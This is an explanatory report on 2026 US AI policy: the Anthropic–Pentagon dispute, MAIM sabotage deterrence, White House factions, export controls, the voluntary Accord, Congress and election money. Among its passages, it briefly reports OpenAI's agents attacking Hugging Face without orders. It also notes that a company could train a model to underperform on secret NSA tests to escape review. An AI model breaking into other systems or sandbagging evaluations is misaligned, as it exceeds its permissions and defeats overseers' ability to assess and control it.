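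xAI had already accepted all lawful uses on classified systems by late February. Google reportedly reached a similar agreement in April, with wording against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons but no right to veto lawful operations. Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's refusal could not keep AI out of these uses, because several other suppliers were willing to sign. It could only make the Pentagon use another company's AI and draw attention to the question.

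### Who should decide

Hegseth and Trump argue that voters elect a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, a private company helps decide how the country fights. A weapon may also contain software from dozens of companies, and commanders could hardly plan a campaign around dozens of moral codes, each of which a new chief executive might change.

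This is a good argument against letting a supplier interfere with a system it has already sold, but a weaker one against a supplier that states its terms in advance and accepts losing the contract. The early legal analysis in Lawfare made a similar distinction, finding real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier but serious legal faults in the designation. The Pentagon could have protected its authority by buying from OpenAI and leaving Anthropic's other customers alone.

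The "elected government" includes Congress as well as the president, and Congress has not decided whether the armed forces may use AI for the two purposes in dispute. Where Congress has set no rule, "all lawful uses" largely means any use the executive branch allows itself.

The case for further limits starts from the many people surveillance used to need. Suppose an agency wanted to read 7,500 words of messages and records a day for each of about 340 million Americans. At 250 words a minute, one person could cover 16 people in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need about 21 million readers. A language model would process the same text as roughly 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person. At ten cents per million tokens, a typical price for a small commercial model, this would cost about $340,000 a day, or $124 million a year.

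The real cost would be higher, because the agency would also have to obtain and store the data and check the results. But a shortage of staff would no longer make the project impossible. Lawmakers could partly rely on that obstacle when they wrote the existing rules.

The law restricts such a programme. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that they do. Even if each purchase is lawful, a model that combines the data could reconstruct much of a person's life.

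People are also a safeguard because they can refuse an illegal order or report it to a journalist. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei worries autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. An AI system might also refuse if its developer trained it to, but the D.C. Circuit has now treated that possibility as a security risk.

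A supplier's contract is still a poor substitute for law. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its limits, so it depended on the Pentagon's honesty. Amodei has asked for new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. If Congress acted, the officials' argument would be much stronger, because "lawful" would then reflect a public decision about AI.

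### Deterrence by sabotage

Some security thinkers want to threaten a rival state's AI projects with sabotage to stop it from gaining an overwhelming lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang headed Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, when the paper came out, and has since moved to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

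They consider a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to disarm or coerce everyone else. If it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. Waiting is dangerous in both cases, so the threatened state has a reason to intervene.

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could start by spying on it, then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb them. Large data centres are hard to hide and to protect. Since each state knows that others could do this to its own project, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect none to make an open bid for dominance. They think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

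To make the arrangement safer, they propose that governments tell one another which projects would provoke sabotage, above all an attempt at full RSI. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept some inspection, so that rivals do not mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. The three also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, much as governments control uranium, and to strengthen America's own chip and drone industries.

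MAIM would let armies use existing AI, while fear of attack would limit the most dangerous research. Its main attraction is that it needs less trust than a negotiated pause. Hendrycks and his co-authors also offer it as an alternative to a secret American crash programme to reach superintelligence first. They expect China to resist such a programme.

A simple inequality, which is not in their paper, helps to explain the main objections. A state has reason to attack a project if

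p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to disaster for that state, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, L is how much the state would lose in the disaster, and C is how much it would expect to lose by attacking, including from retaliation. If p is 10% and q is 50%, L would have to be more than 20 times C.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can tell how dangerous a rival's AI project is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that a state can count a rival's chips and data centres but may miss a better training method, so it could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile launch is easier to recognise.

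Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage may only delay AI development, because a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume training after an attack. Repeated attacks might extend the delay, but they would also lead the target to hide and harden its data centres.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, argues that threatening to attack rivals' AI projects could make a crisis more dangerous. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would require a state to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power. A leader who doubts that the other side would take that risk may carry on developing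 AI.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or precise red lines. Nuclear deterrence held through decades of ambiguity, though there were several false alarms.

OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without orders from any government. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might reasonably have taken it for American sabotage and responded in kind. The 2025 debate largely missed this difficulty.

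Events since 2025 also make it doubtful that MAIM already exists. Amodei has said publicly that AI is beginning to build its successors, yet no government is known to have sabotaged a rival's training run. Sabotage may have been kept secret, or governments may be waiting for full RSI. But if they wait until the danger is certain, they may have very little time to act.

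## How has the split inside the White House shaped American rules?

President Trump's advisers agree that the United States should lead in AI, but in 2026 they disagreed over how closely the government should watch the strongest models before release. Between May and December the administration shelved one executive order, signed a very similar one, put two Anthropic models under export controls for 18 days, and collected a page of voluntary promises from six technology executives.

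### The three camps

According to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), two anonymous senior White House officials described three camps among Trump's advisers in a Politico report in late May. David Sacks, the former AI czar, wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Anthropic's Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look at new models.

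There are reasons to doubt parts of this account. One of the two officials defended the voluntary plan and insisted that Trump had only postponed it, so that official had a reason to blame Sacks for the delay. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* reports that an unnamed official described Wiles as "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road", so her camp and Hegseth's were not sharply divided. A White House spokesperson said the president's team was united.

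Public statements support part of this account. In May, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that future AI models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning government approval before sale. Wiles and Sacks both played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, and Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". The advisers disagreed openly, but people in two of the camps agreed that approval should not be compulsory.

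### Who should test the models

Officials also fought over which agency should do the testing. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Within days CAISI's staff were told, without explanation, to take the announcement off the web.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, instead proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that people involved, again unnamed, called the dispute a "knife fight".

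Both sides had reasonable arguments about who should test the models. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about software flaws and the foreign hackers who exploit them, and much of that knowledge is secret. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if those agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as part of a weapons programme.

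This dispute does not match the three camps, which describe late May fairly well but do not reliably show who would side with whom a month later. Politico's sources placed Cairncross in the middle, trying to satisfy both industry and the security officials, yet his office's plan would have strengthened the intelligence agencies. By June he had also fallen out with Bessent. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

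### From Mythos to the June order

White House officials knew about Anthropic's Mythos model in February, one of them told Politico. By the time the company offered it to selected partners in April, they were worried about critical infrastructure and national security. The Next Web reports that the model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

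At the end of April, Cairncross's office began meeting OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to prepare an executive order. Its lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the draft bypassed the usual review by other agencies. That probably saved time, but it also made last-minute objections more likely.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Sacks had supported the work until then, according to one of the officials, but hours before the signing he phoned the president and told him he was making a mistake. Trump cancelled the ceremony and said he worried that the order "could dull America's edge" in AI.

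The companies' main complaint was about time. The draft suggested they could give the government a model up to 90 days before release. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that several executives said their companies might not be ready to share models that early. Their concern is understandable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 only 48 days apart that autumn, so 90-day reviews would have overlapped, although the government could have reviewed both models at once.

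Wiles then took charge of a group that wanted to revive the order, with Bessent and Cairncross, unnamed aides told WIRED. On 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the ceremony, Trump signed a version in private. Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the two texts were nearly identical. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable differences. The government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role in consultations.

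Under the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works as follows:

1. Within 60 days, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
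3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

Companies do not have to take part, and under Section 3(c) the review plan does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

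Observers disagreed about who had won. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the advocates of speed were still in charge, as the title of its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* shows. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document anyway.

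Cooksey is right about the camps. Wiles and Bessent got the early access they wanted, and the NSA, which belongs to Hegseth's department, got to set the threshold. Sacks got a shorter review. But companies can still refuse the review, so the think tank is right about the effect on developers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out that the order still creates a substantial system for examining models before release. If Congress ever made the review compulsory, the tests and the staff would already exist.

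### The letter of 12 June

The ban on compulsory licensing in section 3(c) applied only to that section of the order. Another clause left every department's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards to Treasury Secretary Bessent. The administration says Anthropic then failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Politico's sources counted Bessent among the supporters of voluntary access, yet he handled the complaint that led to the most coercive measure of the year. Lutnick had been out of favour, according to Axios' sources, but within a week he became one of the most powerful officials in AI policy.

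Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately require a single company to get an export licence. The department usually publishes a list of the goods and technologies that need one. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

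His legal argument had several weak points, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. An earlier rule covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.
- Foreign customers send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but the model stays where it is. In published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that this kind of remote use of software was not an export.
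- One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. His letter covered every foreigner in the world, so it applied to a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian spy.

A bill before Congress would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power, although legislators sometimes confirm a power that already exists. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but a good reason for restricting a model does not give a department the authority to do it.

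Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the letter down. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, House members told Lutnick that he had apparently made "a significant new application" of export powers.

Lutnick had a more predictable option. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have defined the worrying capabilities in technical terms and published a control on them in a category it keeps for new technologies. If export law covers AI models at all, the department could have done this without waiting for Congress, and every developer would have known which capabilities were restricted.

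### GPT-5.6 and the return of access

On 26 June the administration relaxed one restriction and OpenAI accepted another. Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the licence terms, and to change the list of approved users "at any time". Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for releasing these models.

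The same day, OpenAI said it would release its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had given to the government. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the White House had asked it to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. This was a request, not a licence requirement, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the administration had just shut down a competitor's models after calling the competitor unresponsive.

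Sacks objected publicly, writing that Trump had promised to win the AI race through innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios reported that two security evaluations supported his concern, finding that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. If the evaluations were right, delaying an American model would hinder attackers less than officials hoped, though it could still give defenders some time to prepare.

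Investors complained more about the unpredictability of controls than about the controls themselves. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target".

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls on the two Anthropic models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By the same reasoning, he could impose similar controls on another model if he judged that risk to be high.

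### A framework that companies cannot read in public

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 4 August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss it. Officials kept the rules private, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about that, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

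One argument for some secrecy is that a company that knows exactly how the NSA tests a model could train it to do badly on those tests and escape review. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who must decide, how long the decision may take and how a company can appeal. Small developers need this information more than OpenAI, which can ask the White House directly.

In September the rules were still unpublished, and the rivalries had shifted again. Officials at Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were competing for influence, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. A White House spokesperson called the report "fake news". The administration was also debating a new regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American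 stockbrokers under government oversight. Sacks opposed it, saying plenty of laws already applied to AI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

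The signatories promised four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

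The promise to keep models from breaking into other systems addresses the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. It also applies during training, which the June order's review does not cover. Both are improvements on paper. But the executives did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could hire a much stricter auditor than another. They also set no level of danger at which anyone has to stop.

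Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but neither description makes it legally enforceable. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the current terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

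Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected the idea. All three could sign the Accord because it doesn't address speed.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. The new term therefore includes ordinary AI and does not mean that anyone has built a system far more capable than people.

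### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which will consult companies, consumers, operators of critical infrastructure and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton had held the intelligence post only since August, and had earlier been a federal prosecutor and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

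Trump gave every camp a place. The three vice chairs are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles are members, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside.

The intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating models, and their chief now leads the whole effort, as Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* notes. But Sacks's side did well on policy. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the Force would leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risks, and under its charter members are to look for improvements under existing legal powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton told the newspaper that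 "the risk of not being first is high".

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, although the charter allows more time. The report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. This would be a modest requirement, but it would give officials information they now get only if companies volunteer it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

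### The December deadlines and what binds companies

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will monitor their models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls.

The White House also said that each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee review compliance by 31 January, CNA (2026) reported. The word "aim" makes this a weak deadline. A committee that met that day would also have little to review, because the standards could have only just taken effect. The December meeting still made the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

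The table shows what the government could enforce against a company that refused to cooperate.

| Measure in 2026 | What it asks of companies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Offer covered models for up to 30 days' review | None; taking part is voluntary |
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence before giving foreigners access to two models | Civil and criminal penalties, until Lutnick withdrew the letter on 30 June |
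| Request to OpenAI, June | Release GPT-5.6 in stages | None stated |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Nothing so far | None |
| Deadlines, 3 December | Hire auditors, set standards and review compliance by fixed dates | None |

Other laws still apply. The June order directed prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI, under existing statutes. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept its promises under the Accord might also face action for deceiving customers or investors. That risk could lead companies to report their audits honestly or to say very little about them.

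### How much the split explains

In *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz blames staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for disrupting the administration's plan to avoid regulation. A stronger claim is that a White House whose members cannot agree on stable rules will rely on orders to individual companies and voluntary promises.

The division clearly affected the timing of the executive order. Trump dropped it after a call from one adviser and signed it after others organised to bring it back. But this delayed the order by only 12 days, and compliance was already voluntary when Sacks objected. Even if everyone had agreed with Wiles and Bessent in May, companies would still have been free to refuse.

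The speed of events explains the government's lack of a review procedure in June better than the cancelled signing ceremony does. Even if Trump had signed on 21 May, officials would have had until 20 July to design the review, more than five weeks after Lutnick sent his letter. But speed is only a partial explanation, because officials had known about Mythos since February and a united group might have started work then. Trump's summit in Beijing in May also took up time, according to Axios.

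Industry lobbying helps to explain the shorter review period. Sacks passed on the companies' concerns, and Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credits them with the cancellation. But lobbying delayed the order only briefly, and the industry disliked much of what Trump signed. Lobbying explains the June letter only in an unexpected way, because a company's complaint set off the restriction. Businesses had easy access to powerful officials, but not all of them used it to ask for less control.

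Trump's own views explain more. He has consistently opposed heavy regulation, and no adviser is known to have brought him a compulsory licensing scheme to sign. He seems easier to persuade on the details, since in June he accepted almost everything he had rejected in May. That gives advisers a strong incentive to be the last to make their case to him.

The limits of presidential power matter too. Trump's White House both asked companies to cooperate and stretched an older law. If Frazier is right that only Congress can require models to be vetted before release, even a united White House would have had only those two options.

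The split explains what happened after June most convincingly. The emergency had passed, yet in September officials were still arguing over a new regulator and had not published the rules for reviewing models. The need for speed cannot account for that, and neither can the lack of new legislation, because the administration could have published its own procedures at any time. Nobody had settled whether Commerce, the Treasury, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would make the next decision, so a developer had to guess which official to satisfy. Lutnick's letter shows the danger, since Commerce acted without review by other agencies.

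President Biden's White House, which was less visibly divided over AI, offers a rough comparison. It also began with voluntary promises from leading companies, in July 2023. Three months later, Biden signed an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his advisers have not produced a general, published rule of that kind.

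## How do Congress, elections and political money change the balance?

Congress could replace the White House's voluntary promises with binding law, but each party is divided over what that law should do. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and take over in January 2027, though Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

### Republicans

Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks want a single permissive national rule, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has often sided with them. Their Republican opponents include Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and family-policy groups. They worry about lost jobs, children using chatbots and the power of a few rich companies. In January Bannon said that behind the scenes "this battle of AI regulation dwarfs everything else", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Inside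 ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*.

Some evangelical Christians have another objection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that they believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. A law that protected workers and children would not satisfy them, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence could take humanity's place.

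Tim Estes, whose company uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that at least 80% of Trump's base disagrees with the technology investors. He cited no survey. Votes in Congress depend more on Republicans who have not chosen a side, and The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* puts most elected Republicans in this group. They favour business, often know little about AI policy, and usually go along with the investors while making minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity. Sustained public hostility to AI could change their position.

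### Democrats

In January 2026, 11 advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that the heads of his new AI commission had deep ties to the technology industry, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). One of those heads, Representative Ted Lieu of California, wanted a federal standard and asked companies whether they would rather have rules from 17 states or from Congress. Progressives preferred Bernie Sanders's proposal to stop building data centres. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the proposal "idiocy" in March.

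The two sides have since moved closer. Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. It lasts one year, and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who wanted three, is campaigning to extend it (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*). Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar ban, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

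They still disagree about stopping development. Warner wants a federal process to test and verify models, while Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

### The attempt to override state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written many of the rules. Most technology companies prefer preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

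In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others protested to her office.

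On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters knew by then that they had lost. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only no vote, so even Cruz voted to remove a measure he had championed. The rebellion by Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson is more telling, because Republicans could have passed the budget bill without any Democratic votes.

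Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some federal broadband money. It directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

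Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order repeals nothing by itself. The administration has to win in court, persuade Congress, or make states afraid of losing money.

In a four-page framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The recommendations were not binding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Two days earlier, Blackburn had published her own draft, which she said Trump had asked her to write. It differed from the framework on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

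### From a freeze to a floor

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers also objected. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

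In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The July text would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

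After the election Trahan changed the bill's approach. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would keep a state law in force if it protects people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would stand. Trahan's proposal matches the federal minimum that Amodei endorsed in November. It would be harder to apply to a state law with stricter audits but looser reporting, because somebody would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall.

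Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She also wants companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some substance. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, points to state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)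 shows that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the association's own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

Schruers says that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That is a reason to harmonise rules on age checks or deepfakes, but a much weaker reason to override state laws on frontier models, which mostly apply to a few companies that can easily afford lawyers.

### What the states did anyway

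California enacted SB 53, its AI safety law, in autumn 2025. Hochul signed New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, in December, days after Trump's order. Illinois took a narrower step in August 2025, barring companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although Schruers's association had asked for a veto.

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, and no court had ruled yet. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after businesses complained.

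The administration's influence is easier to see in Utah. Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child-protection plans for popular chatbots. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

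Trump had promised in his order that his proposed federal law would leave state child-safety rules alone, but his staff still opposed a state bill that contained some. Fiefia later unseated a Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, though that does not show that AI decided the race.

### Two rival funds

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and supports a single national framework for AI. Public First formed later that year to oppose Leading the Future, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican.

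The table's fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which is based on a review of federal filings, and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
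|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that replace state ones | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Leading donors | Greg and Anna Brockman; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half; Dario Amodei |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million by September |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

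The filings do not show all of the money or where it came from. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported receiving $50.3 million directly, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its network also includes a non-profit that can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

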